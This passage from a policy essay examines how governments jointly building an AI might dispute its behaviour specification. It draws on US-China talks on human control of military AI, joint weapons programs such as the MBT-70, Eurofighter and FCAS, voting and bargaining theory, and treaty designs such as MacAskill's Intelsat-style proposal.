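This may be little more than courtesy toward a president who cares strongly about which words are used. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a future system that far exceeds people at almost everything. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, and neither has said publicly what counts as one. A "super intelligence incident" might not cover anything today's models do if the term is used as researchers use it. A joint AI would raise a simpler version of the same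 problem, because it would need a word for itself whenever a user asked what it was.

The two accounts of Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, also differ, this time on human oversight. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". It also quotes Xinhua's report of a broader remark by Xi, that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither wording appeared in a joint text, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

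An officer who approves 300 targets in ten minutes is involved in the decisions, but many people would deny that he controls them. Someone would also have to decide which military actions are "major". The oversight clause worked fairly well in the hospital case because the members would want the same result, but here each army might want the interpretation that lets it act faster than its rival.

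### Could a vague text become more precise with use?

Defenders of such texts can answer that governments have to start somewhere. Several experts made this case to VOA about the US-China dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. If the two governments had insisted on defining an "incident" first, they might still have no channel.

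UNESCO's text has had some influence since its members adopted it. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Latin American and Caribbean countries aligned their 2023 Santiago Declaration with its principles and set up a working group to create a regional council on AI. Even in Russia, whose government had resisted the text, a university held a conference in October 2023 on putting it into practice (Pankova, *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"*, 2023). The conference is weak evidence that anyone changed an AI system, but it suggests that Russian officials and academics saw value in associating themselves with the text.

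The Antarctic Treaty provides better data on what happens after a first agreement. Its members adopt measures by consensus, so any member can block one. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) examined 366 proposals that members had submitted since 1991. Members adopted 80 percent of the proposals to revise an existing arrangement at the meeting where they submitted them, but only 38 percent of the proposals for something new. In 2025, for example, they revised the management plan for one emperor penguin colony but still disagreed about special protection for the species.

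This partly supports the defenders. If existing rules are easier to revise than new ones are to create, a joint project might benefit from adopting an imperfect clause on surveillance early and improving it later. But anything the members leave out at the start may then stay out for a long time. The analogy is limited because many revisions of a management plan are probably routine, and the two kinds of proposal may differ in how controversial they are.

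van Elteren and Kleshnina also built a mathematical model of consensus that helps explain why unanimous texts can be so thin. In the model, each member has a limit on how demanding a proposal it will let pass. The proposal cannot go beyond the lowest of these limits, even if every other member wants more. A member that opposes the proposal may still stand aside, if blocking it would cost more in future cooperation than the member would gain now. The record then looks the same as if everyone had been enthusiastic. UNESCO's unanimous adoption therefore reveals little about how Russia or Iran would behave if the same words began to control an AI they were paying for.

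Vague legal wording often becomes precise, usually because someone has the authority to interpret it. Courts, for example, have spent decades deciding case by case what "freedom of expression" covers. UNESCO has no court for its Recommendation, so its members can keep their different readings indefinitely. In a joint project, the people who write the raters' instructions would fill the role of a court by default, making thousands of small rulings before the AI was released.

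The members could do this openly by attaching decided cases to each clause. OpenAI's Model Spec already pairs many of its rules with sample requests and answers. The governments could adopt UNESCO's wording on human oversight, add the hospital's request, and agree that the AI should wake a doctor. They might well disagree about the police request, but they would find out before training the model, when they could still leave such software out of the project.

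## What happens when partner states disagree over a jointly built weapon?

Unlike UNESCO's members, governments that develop a weapon together can't leave a disputed requirement vague for long, because their engineers have to build something. Like a joint AI project, these programs are expensive, secret and hard for some partners to replace. But the partners mostly argued over what their armed forces needed and whose factories got the work, and hardly at all over political values. The programs are therefore better evidence of how partners handle a dispute than of what members of an AI project would disagree about.

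### A tank with two main weapons

In 1963 the United States and West Germany agreed to develop a single tank, the MBT-70. McNaugher (1981) reports in *Collaborative Development of Main Battle Tanks*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that the two armies expected to fight in different ways and that neither would give up any requirement it considered critical. The US Army wanted the tank to fire its Shillelagh guided missile, and the Germans wanted a conventional gun. The negotiators used a computer simulation to help weigh such choices, but they mostly ended up combining both armies' requirements. The Americans agreed to modify the Shillelagh system so that it could also fire ordinary shells.

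The modification was slow, difficult and expensive, so the German army began developing its own 120mm gun as an alternative. The partners also duplicated work on the engine and the suspension. In principle the partners could have relaxed the requirements, but by then each one was part of a delicate balance between the two armies and their industries. McNaugher calls duplication "a way of escaping compromise". By the time the first prototypes appeared in 1967, there was little hope of a single standard tank.

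The MBT-70's price rose to about $1 million per tank, five times the original estimate, according to Defense Media Network. Germany sharply reduced its part in the project in 1969, and the United States ended joint development early in 1970. Germany then built the Leopard 2. The United States tried a simpler version of the MBT-70 on its own, but Congress canceled that too, and the army succeeded only after starting again with a new design, which became the M1 Abrams. *Department of Defense Consideration of West Germany's Leopard* (1977), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributes both cancellations to cost and complexity.

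In 1974 the two countries then agreed to look at a smaller step, exchanging components, and in January 1978 the US Army chose the German 120mm gun for later versions of the Abrams. A fight in Congress held up even this exchange for a year, because members feared it would delay the new tank. McNaugher still thought partners were more likely to succeed by exchanging parts than by designing a whole tank together, because an exchange disturbs fewer of each army's requirements.

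### Two attempts at a common frigate

In the 1980s the United States, Canada and six European NATO countries planned a common frigate, the NFR-90. History of War's *NFR90 Frigate* reports that each government approved only one stage at a time, and that all work had to stop while they negotiated the next. The partners also had trouble dividing the work, because a fair division often conflicted with an economical one. The US Navy preferred ships that could do many jobs and disliked a design built mainly for air defense. Britain worried that the frigate would not meet its need to replace its aging Type 42 destroyers.

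Britain left the $13 billion NATO frigate project in September 1989, as soon as it had the right to. It cited missed deadlines and poor prospects for a common design, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Britain Quitting NATO Frigate Project*. The project collapsed in 1990. In *Project Horizon Design Management in a Multinational Environment*, van Griethuysen and Juliot (1996) blame both the mismatched schedules for the ship and its combat systems and the growing number of national variants, which eventually undermined the benefit of sharing costs.

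A month after Britain withdrew, a British minister told the House of Lords that the navy still needed an air-defense frigate around the turn of the century (Hansard, 1989). Britain therefore joined France and Italy in a new project, Horizon, and the three navies signed a joint requirement at the end of 1992. Germany, Spain and the Netherlands formed a second group with the more modest aim of buying some equipment together but designing their ships separately.

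The Horizon partners tried to avoid the earlier mistakes. They set up a joint office in London that could make technical decisions itself, and shared out the senior posts instead of appointing one person from each country to every job. The requirement allowed seven national variants, mostly so that ships could use the navies' existing torpedoes and helicopters or house crews with different rank structures. A government that wanted any other variant needed approval from the heads of procurement or the navies, and had to pay the identifiable extra cost itself. Van Griethuysen and Juliot, who both worked on the project, expected these conditions to make governments compromise.

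Britain left the Common New Generation Frigate project with France and Italy in April 1999. History of War's *Horizon Common New Generation Frigate* lists British complaints about the time it took to reach consensus, British industry's share of the work, the price and the management. The navies also wanted different ships. Britain needed one that could protect a whole fleet far from home, while France and Italy could accept a shorter reach. By then, delays had cost the British defense ministry £537 million, according to *Tri-National Common New Generation Frigate (CNGF)*.

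France and Italy built two Horizon ships each. Britain designed its own ship, the Type 45 destroyer, but kept the missile system it was developing with them. The Type 45 also ran late and over budget, and Britain bought six instead of the twelve it had hoped for.

### France leaves one fighter project and loses another

Britain, West Germany and France failed to agree on a joint fighter in 1981. *Eurofighter Typhoon*, a history by Britain's Royal Air Force, mentions the usual problems of money and differing requirements, as well as disputes with France over who would lead the project and which engine to use. A second attempt brought in Italy and Spain. France wanted a fairly light aircraft that could also fly from carriers, with the French company Dassault leading the design. The others wanted a heavier fighter and had no need for a carrier version. France left in 1985 and built the Rafale,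 while the other four built the Eurofighter.

The two aircraft then competed for the same customers. For example, both reached the final round of a large Indian competition, which the Rafale won in 2012.

France's next joint fighter project ended in a similar dispute. President Macron and Chancellor Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. The partners planned a fighter for about 2040 that would fly with drones and exchange data over a secure network, the "combat cloud". The project was estimated to cost around €100 billion. France again needed an aircraft that could operate from a carrier, and this time also one that could carry nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that the German armed forces needed neither capability, according to Journal de l'Économie's *C'est fini. C'est derrière nous*.

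The companies disagreed as well. In 2019 they had agreed that Dassault would lead work on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the combat cloud. But after Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries. Dassault wanted effective control of the fighter. Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale* (2026) reports that Dassault sought 80 percent of the project, while the German side expected equal shares. Early in 2026 the head of Airbus suggested building two separate versions. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* reports that this suggestion made the dispute worse.

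Merz and Macron agreed in June 2026 to scrap the joint fighter, Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. By then the partners had committed about €3.4 billion without building an airworthy demonstrator, according to *The Death of FCAS*, a newsletter article in which Julien puts most of the blame on Germany and Airbus.

Germany's defense minister, Boris Pistorius, told French and German legislators on 9 November that the companies were to blame, not the governments, and that the project had begun with too much "ideological superstructure" and too little attention to organization and contracts (UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*). A minister has an obvious reason to say this, and the governments themselves disagreed about carriers and nuclear weapons. But he may be partly right, because the head of the French air force, Jérôme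 Bellanger, said that he and his German counterpart agreed about the future of air combat (Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*, 2026).

France now plans a national fighter for 2040. Days after FCAS collapsed, Airbus and seven other companies prepared to launch a rival group called Team Gen 6 (Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*). Germany intends to choose by the end of March 2027 between joining the Global Combat Air Programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, which aims for a fighter around 2035, and having Airbus develop one with other European partners for the early 2040s (Presse Augsburg's *Pistorius will Kampfjet-Entscheidung bis Ende März 2027* (2026)).

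According to Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace* (2026), German officials wrote a report favoring a new project because the other three countries have already divided up the work on theirs. The article also describes Spain as waiting for Germany because Spain's main aircraft manufacturer is part of Airbus. If a joint AI project split, a smaller partner that depended on another member's data centers could be in the same position.

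Some of the cooperation survived. In July France and Germany agreed to work on a common standard that would let their combat aircraft and drones operate together, according to Boursorama's *Berlin et Paris resserrent les rangs après l'échec du Scaf* (2026). Their agenda that week also included pooling computing capacity for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Germany, France meet for key defense talks after jet project collapse* (2026). Less than five months later, they launched the European Future AI Initiative with five other countries, so a costly failure in one joint technology did not stop them from pursuing another.

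### Why the Tornado survived

Months before FCAS collapsed, the EU's defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, called it a failure and said Europe lacked successful examples of large multinational defense projects, according to Fox News' *Europe's $116B fighter jet 'failure' raises fresh doubts* (2026). Probably the best counterexample is the Tornado, a low-level bomber that Britain, West Germany and Italy began developing in 1969. It first flew in 1974 and entered service around 1980, and the partners built nearly 1,000.

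Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands took part in the early planning of the Tornado combat aircraft but dropped out. Germany at first wanted one seat and Britain wanted two, so the designers worked on both versions until Germany accepted the second seat. Britain later wanted an additional version to defend its airspace, and paid for it alone. The new radar for that version was late, so the first aircraft flew with ballast in the nose instead.

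Several things seem to have held the program together. All three countries needed to replace aging aircraft and wanted roughly the same kind of bomber. Britain had no good alternative, because it had canceled its own bomber in 1965 and France had left their joint project in 1967. Britain and Germany each had 42.5 percent of the work, so neither could easily treat the other as a junior partner. It is impossible to tell from one program which of these mattered most. But Britain's extra version suggests that a partner's special demand need not break up a project if that partner pays for it and the others can ignore it.

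### How Turkey lost the F-35

In July 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the F-35, the American-led stealth fighter program, after Turkey received the first parts of a Russian air-defense system, the S-400. The United States feared that the system's radar would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey had joined the program as a partner in 2002, its factories made about 900 parts for the aircraft, and it planned to buy 100 of the jets.

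The Turkish government objected to its expulsion from the F-35 program, but the United States controlled the technology and could keep the aircraft. Still, the Pentagon estimated that replacing the Turkish suppliers would cost at least $500 million, and some of them went on making parts for years because the Pentagon could not replace them at once. Turkey put more effort into developing its own fighter, which first flew in 2024 with American engines.

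Of these cases, this one most resembles a dispute over political alignment, though the immediate issue was security. It also suggests that a treaty on a joint AI should specify when members may expel another member and whether the expelled member would keep its access.

### Does building together cost more?

Partners expect to save money by paying for development only once. Defense economists use a rule of thumb to estimate how much of that saving partners lose. If development would cost one country *D*, then *n* partners together spend about *D* × √*n*, or *D*/√*n* each. Four partners would spend twice as much in total as one country, but each would pay half what it would alone. A similar rule multiplies the development time by the cube root of *n*, so a ten-year project would take four partners about 16 years.

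Under these rules, a project with the nine founders in MacAskill's design would cost three times as much in total and take roughly twice as long. This is only an illustration, because the rules come from weapons programs, mostly aircraft, and nobody has tested them on software. But even a much smaller delay would matter, because an AI model can fall behind the frontier within months.

The rules are also weak evidence about weapons. There have been few large collaborative programs, and they differ in much more than the number of partners. Governments may choose to collaborate on projects that are too ambitious to afford alone and would have run late anyway. They may also give low estimates at the start to persuade one another to sign, which makes the later overrun look worse.

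The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what a national program would have cost. McNaugher found no way in which collaboration on tanks had saved money or time and thought it had probably taken more of both, but he said precise figures were impossible without a national program for comparison. RAND researchers later compared cost growth between American aircraft developed jointly by several branches of the armed forces and aircraft developed for a single branch. Nine years into full development, costs had risen by an average of 65 percent for the joint aircraft and 24 percent for the others. However, the study covered only a handful of programs, and the partners were branches of one country's forces rather than sovereign states.

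France's exit in 1985 allows a rough comparison, because both sides then built a fighter. Panorama's *Nuovi caccia francesi, Germania fuori dai giochi* (2026) counts 18 years from the exit until the Eurofighter entered service in 2003, and criticizes the consortium for its delays. But the French navy received its first Rafales only about two years before the Eurofighter entered service, and the French air force did not have an operational squadron until 2006. Defense cuts after the Cold War caused part of the delay on both sides. On this evidence, France gained a carrier-capable aircraft and control over the design by leaving, but saved little time.

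### Would an AI project follow the same paths?

The MBT-70 negotiators could add a missile to a gun because a tank can carry both. Adding each government's demands to an AI's behavior specification would be even easier, because written rules have no physical weight. The added rules would cause problems later, mostly needless refusals. Some demands can't be combined at all, because the AI cannot both write a leaflet for a user and refuse to write it.

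The history of the tank also gives reason to worry about revision. Developers discover in testing that some clauses don't work and have to change them. If each clause was included to get a government to sign, changing one might reopen the whole agreement, as it threatened to with the tank. Engineers might then keep a clause they know is faulty, or quietly work around it.

National variants would probably add less to the cost of an AI than they did to the cost of the frigates. Each version of a ship needs its own drawings, trials and spare parts, but behavior layers are cheap, so the members could add several and still save money on the base model. Horizon's rule that a government pays for its own variant would therefore hardly discourage anyone. Somebody would still have to test every version for dangerous behavior, and the members might not want to fund an AI that says things abroad that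 they reject at home.

Partners in weapons programs usually receive work in proportion to what they pay, whether or not their companies are the best at it. The Eurofighter's left wing comes from Italy and its right wing from Spain, and each of the four countries has its own assembly line. The A400M transport aircraft, which seven European countries ordered in 2003, illustrates the risk of dividing work this way. Under political pressure, Airbus chose a new engine from a European consortium over a Canadian offer. Problems with the engine's control software then contributed to a delay of about four years, and the governments had to agree to a €3.5 billion rescue.

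Member states can't each build a separate piece of an AI model, but they could divide up the data centers, the collection of training data, the rating of answers and the testing. An unnecessary data center in a member state would mostly waste money. If the members gave a country the rating work because it was owed a share of the project, that country would also gain more influence over the AI's values, possibly without anyone having decided that it should. If members took turns running the safety tests, a weak team might miss a dangerous flaw.

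Horizon had a better rule. Its partners wanted each country's share of the work to match its share of the payments over the whole program, not for every piece of equipment. An AI project could likewise choose the best team for the safety tests and compensate the other members with other work.

A member state that left to start a rival program would be a greater danger with a jointly built AI than with a jointly built weapon, because it could take more with it. After FCAS collapsed, France's defense minister said that almost all of the €2.5 billion investment would help the country continue work on a fighter, according to Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*. Even if she was right, France still has to design, build and test an aircraft. A government that left an AI project with a copy of the weights would already have a finished model. It could retrain the model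 to follow its own rules, perhaps within weeks, and the remaining members could not take the copy back.

A project could prevent this by guarding its weights well, but researchers who went home would still remember which training methods had worked and which had failed. That could save a rival months of experiments, though they would need a very large number of chips to use the knowledge. France could leave the Eurofighter group because it had companies that could design a fighter, an engine and a radar. Few governments could train a frontier model alone, so most members of a joint AI project would be closer to Spain's present position than to France's. The lead state would be the main exception, so its threat to leave would count for more in any argument over the specification.

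Political values might be harder to bargain over than tanks and ships. A country that loses the contract for an engine can accept one for the wings, but no contract would let a German minister ignore a ruling of the Constitutional Court. On the other hand, a clause about banned parties would not close any factories, so companies and unions, which joined the dispute over FCAS, would have little reason to join this one. France's nuclear requirement is perhaps the closest these programs came to a dispute over values, because it followed from a national doctrine that no partner could expect France to give up. Money and nine years of talks did not produce a fighter that suited both France and Germany.

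## How would voting rules, vetoes and exit threats shape the specification?

Members of a joint AI project who can't agree on a clause could put it to a vote. The voting rule would determine how many governments have to accept the clause, and so how much each could demand for its consent. A government that lost the vote could still leave, as partners in several joint weapons programs did, or threaten to leave unless the others gave way. Economists and political scientists have studied both voting and exit, but mostly with voters, parliaments and companies in mind, so their conclusions apply to governments that share an AI only by analogy. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

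### How many governments should have to agree?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared two drawbacks of group decisions: members lose out when the others outvote them, and reaching agreement takes time and concessions. If a rule requires more votes, members lose less often but bargain for longer. Agreement becomes especially hard to reach close to unanimity, because each member knows that the others need its vote.

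For a project with nine members, the costs of deciding one clause might look like this:

| Votes needed | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| 6 | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| 7 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 8 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| 9 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Requiring seven votes works best here, but the best rule depends on the subject. If the clause concerned how formally the AI addresses its users, being outvoted might do only a quarter as much harm, and a bare majority of five would be best. If it concerned banned political parties, being outvoted might do ten times as much harm, and unanimity would be best despite the long negotiations. For this reason, Buchanan and Tullock expected people to choose different rules for different kinds of decision.

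Unanimity also lets a member demand something unrelated in exchange for its vote. Suppose all nine governments want the AI to refuse help with nerve gas. One of them could still withhold its vote until the others agree that the AI will never mock that country's president.

The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1975 that unanimity protects members only from new decisions. A government that suffers under an existing clause can't get rid of it if even one other member wants to keep it.

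### Why the first draft matters

A veto player is a party whose consent is needed to change the existing rule. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that rules become harder to change as veto players' preferences move further apart.

Suppose three members score how readily the AI should help with political leaflets, from 0 (it refuses them all) to 10 (it writes them all). They prefer scores of 2, 5 and 8, and each accepts only changes that bring the AI closer to its own score. If the first draft sets the score at 3 and changes require unanimity, the score stays at 3, because the member who prefers 2 blocks any increase and the other two block any decrease. Any other starting score between 2 and 8 would also stay in place. If two votes out of three were enough, the members who prefer 5 and 8 could raise the score, and repeated votes would tend to end at 5, the middle position.

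A more extreme draft could change even under unanimity. If it set the score at 10, all three members would accept anything between 6 and 10. The result would depend on who may propose the replacement. The member at 8 would propose 8, and the member at 2 would propose a score just above 6.

How hard a specification is to revise depends less on the number of vetoes than on who holds them. A fourth member with a veto would change nothing if it preferred a score of 6, but if it preferred 0, no draft from 0 to 8 could be changed. Giving New Zealand a veto alongside Australia and Britain might therefore make a specification only slightly harder to revise, if at all, while giving China one would probably make it harder.

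The members would probably start from the specification of the company they hire, so their choice of company could easily affect the AI's conduct more than most later votes on individual clauses. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's account of MacAskill's design, choosing the company is a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes.

The members would also have to decide what happens while they disagree. If the company's text stays in force, governments that like it have less reason to compromise. If nobody may release the AI until every member approves the text, the government that most wants an early release has to make concessions. The members could choose a separate default for each subject, so that without an agreed clause the AI refuses requests about weapons but answers questions about politics. They could also let clauses expire, which would reduce the advantage of whoever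 wrote the first draft. But if renewal required unanimity, a single government could end a ban on helping users make nerve gas.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Majority voting avoids deadlock but can produce a specification that no member would have written. Suppose countries A, B and C vote separately on three clauses about leaflets for banned parties.

| Clause | A | B | C | Result |
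|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all members' party bans alike | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Refuse leaflets for parties banned in A | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
| Refuse leaflets for parties banned in B | No | Yes | No | Fails |

Each country's position is consistent. A trusts its own courts but not B's, B wants the AI to respect both countries' bans, and C wants it to respect neither. Yet the adopted text requires the AI to treat all bans alike and to respect only A's. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of voting on such questions separately can always avoid contradictions if it treats all voters and all questions alike. Unless the governments noticed the contradiction, the people who write the raters' instructions would have to decide which clause to ignore.

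The members could vote on complete texts instead, but each text might lose to one of the others. Suppose A most wants the AI to enforce only A's bans, but prefers no bans to enforcing both A's and B's. B most wants both countries' bans enforced, but prefers enforcing only A's to enforcing none. C would prefer no bans, but dislikes unequal treatment even more than bans. A majority (B and C) then prefers enforcing both countries' bans to enforcing only A's. Another majority (A and C) prefers enforcing none to enforcing both, and a third (A and B) prefers enforcing only A's to enforcing none. If the members vote on two texts and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the official who sets the order of votes decides the outcome.

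### Who could block a clause in MacAskill's design?

MacAskill's design gives governments votes in proportion to the share of the project they own. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 52 percent and the eight other founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent is reserved for countries in good standing, mainly those that don't train frontier models without permission. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies and individuals would get no votes.

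Under the draft treaty, most decisions need a simple majority, but constraints on the specification need two-thirds of the votes. One suggested constraint would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If all equity holders vote, passing a constraint takes 66.67 of the 100 points, so the United States needs 14.67 points from other governments.

But the treaty doesn't specify whether equity without votes counts toward the total. It is also unclear whether the 10 reserved points carry votes. The table shows how much depends on these two questions, assuming every government with votes casts them.

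| Assumption | Votes needed | What the United States needs from others | Who else can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points vote | 66.67 | 14.67 | Governments holding more than 33.33 points |
| The 23 points for sale don't vote but count toward the total | 66.67 | 14.67 | Governments holding more than 10.33 points |
| The 23 points don't vote or count | 51.33 of 77 | Nothing | Nobody |
| Neither the 23 nor the 10 reserved points vote or count | 44.67 of 67 | Nothing | Nobody |

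When all 100 points are cast, the eight other founders can't block a clause by themselves, because they have only 15. Even with every reserved point they would have 25, so they would need the votes of governments that had bought a large part of the equity for sale.

If the 23 points are unsold or held by companies, and only voting equity counts, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It could then write constraints on the specification without the support of any ally. It would lose this advantage once other governments bought slightly more than one of the 23 points, so it would have little reason to hurry the sale, and the members would be adopting the first specification in the meantime.

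The essay that contains the draft treaty describes a safeguard that would also require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would then need five other founders however the equity was divided, and any four founders could block a clause. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, as could the four founders from the chip supply chain.

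The draft treaty omits this requirement, and that omission matters more to the smaller founders than their 15 points do. Two-thirds of the votes can also amend the treaty itself, so in the 52-of-77 case the United States could change the other safeguards too.

The United States can block a major decision under every assumption, because the other governments never hold more than 48 points. If the first specification suits Washington, the others can't change it without American consent.

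### How the original Intelsat voted

The satellite organization on which MacAskill modeled his design had a voting rule that its largest member could never satisfy alone. The 1964 text, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes equal to its share of the costs. The United States began with 61 percent, Britain with 8.4, and France and West Germany with 6.1 each. The members' representatives had to try to agree unanimously, but if they failed, a simple majority could decide most matters.

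Decisions on fourteen important matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, required the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. Because the threshold rose and fell with the largest member's votes, that member needed support from others however many shares were unsold. If MacAskill's treaty used this rule, the United States would need half of the other 25 votes in the 52-of-77 case, instead of none.

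The exact vote shares and thresholds also determined which allies the United States needed. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent, which was not enough without some European votes. But after 60 days without a decision on the type of satellite or on particular budgets, contracts and launches, the United States needed only 8.5 percent from other members and could proceed with those three countries alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States had insisted on including them in the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc.

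For those matters, a united Europe had a veto that lasted only two months. A joint AI project could use similar delays for clauses that it can't leave open, such as one on how to respond to a newly discovered method of attack. A government would have time to object and propose something better, but could not block the clause indefinitely. For a clause about banned parties, a German government might find this no better than having no veto.

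Most of Intelsat's decisions were unanimous in practice, according to Forethought. The voting rules may still have influenced those decisions, since members who know they would lose a vote have a reason to compromise beforehand.

The Europeans accepted American dominance partly because the treaty promised a new negotiation later. They expected the American lead to shrink, and it did. Permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. By then the United States had secured the type of satellite it wanted. MacAskill's treaty is also provisional, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The smaller founders would take a bigger risk than the Europeans did, because the lead state's advantage might grow in the meantime.

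### Two vetoes on a ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a treaty with much stronger vetoes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligent AI safely. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A council initially made up of only the United States and China would govern the treaty and adopt new policies only by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations could start only after inspectors from both countries approved them in writing.

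These vetoes suit the treaty's purpose because a training run doesn't happen if the United States and China disagree about whether it is safe. In a joint project that already had an AI in use, the same vetoes would mean that either country could block changes to the AI's behavior, including behavior that the other now considered dangerous.

Deadlock could leave even the proposed ban outdated. The researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations three years from now would match one trained with 27 times as many today. Their treaty restricts research to slow this trend, but if the limit still had to be lowered, either country could refuse.

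Scher and colleagues partly address this with an emergency power. The head of the technical body can change certain limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A joint project could give its safety team a similar power over the specification. The team could add a refusal on the day it discovered a dangerous use, and the governments would then have a month to negotiate. The members would have to confine the power to subjects such as weapons, or officials could use it to temporarily ban political speech before an election.

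### What is leaving worth?

A government with few votes may still have influence if the others would lose something when it left. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described two responses open to a dissatisfied member: "exit", which means leaving, and "voice", which means complaining or pressing for change from within. A believable threat to leave can make others listen. But leaving can weaken the side that the departing members supported, because those who care most may leave first. Suppose five of nine members want the AI to discuss religion freely and four want strict limits. If the two most committed to free discussion leave in protest, the stricter side wins by four votes to three.

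Nash's bargaining theory gives one way to put a value on such threats. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash analyzed a bargain between two people, and his method extends to more. Each party has an outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. If *x* is what a party gets from the agreement and *d* is its outside option, Nash's solution for three parties is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

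(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × (*x*₃ − *d*₃)

Nash showed that this product follows from a few conditions, for example that equally placed parties get equal shares and that the parties don't pass up an agreement that would be better for everyone. He did not claim that people calculate it.

Suppose a joint AI is worth a total of 100 points to its three members, counting both its benefits and the clauses each one wants. Without an agreement, the lead state could get 40 points from a national program, country B could get 15 from a smaller program, and country C could get 5 by buying access to a foreign AI. That totals 60 points, so cooperation adds 40. If the members can divide the value freely, Nash's bargaining solution gives each one what it could get without an agreement, plus a third of the 40 points added by cooperation.

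| Situation | Lead state | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside options of 40, 15 and 5 | 53.3 | 28.3 | 18.3 |
| C improves its own outside option from 5 to 20 | 48.3 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| C can reduce the lead state's outside option from 40 to 25 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 23.3 |

C gains by building an alternative, even one it never uses. C also gains if it can harm the lead state's program, perhaps by withholding chipmaking equipment. In that case, B benefits as much as C, even though B threatens no one.

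Other theorists doubt that a poor alternative helps at all. If C can expect about a third of the value by staying, nobody will believe that it would leave for 5 points, or even for 20. Only the lead state's 40 points would matter, because they exceed an equal share. The lead state would get 40, and B and C would get 30 each. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the two predictions on pairs of bargainers in 1989 and found that the second fitted the results better. If governments behave similarly, most small members would gain little by threatening to leave.

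Both predictions assume that parties can trade concessions in small amounts, so they are less useful for a clause that a government's constitution forbids it to accept.

### How the United States changed a treaty without a vote

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, negotiated a binding convention on AI between 2022 and 2024. Only member countries could vote, but the United States, which took part as an observer, obtained one of the most important changes to the text.

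Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the negotiations, partly from interviews, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the convention to cover private companies unless a government opted out. The United States wanted it to cover only public authorities and companies acting for them, unless a government opted in. Both proposals let each government choose whether to cover other companies, so the dispute was over the default.

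A meeting in January 2024 ended in stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the convention applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The American position prevailed that March. The Commission obtained a smaller concession, which requires each government to declare, when it ratifies, how it will treat companies. Hoxtell notes that this spared the United States the embarrassment of openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

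The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) regretted that the text did not cover public and private bodies equally. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the available negotiating documents, found that the negotiators had lowered protection more generally.

The threat was probably only one of the reasons. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries already preferred a flexible treaty with many signatories to a strict one with few. It was also easier for them to give way because the EU's own AI Act would still bind companies in Europe. Members of a joint project wouldn't have this protection if they all had to use the same model.

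The United States gave way on national security. It had wanted the convention to cover security agencies, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on theirs. But EU governments had not authorized the Commission to negotiate about national security, and the final text exempts it. On companies, the American negotiators likewise argued that domestic law left them no room. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can benefit from being unable to concede, because the other side must then either accept the demand or have no agreement. A German delegation with a ruling from the Constitutional Court could use the same tactic in a dispute over banned parties.

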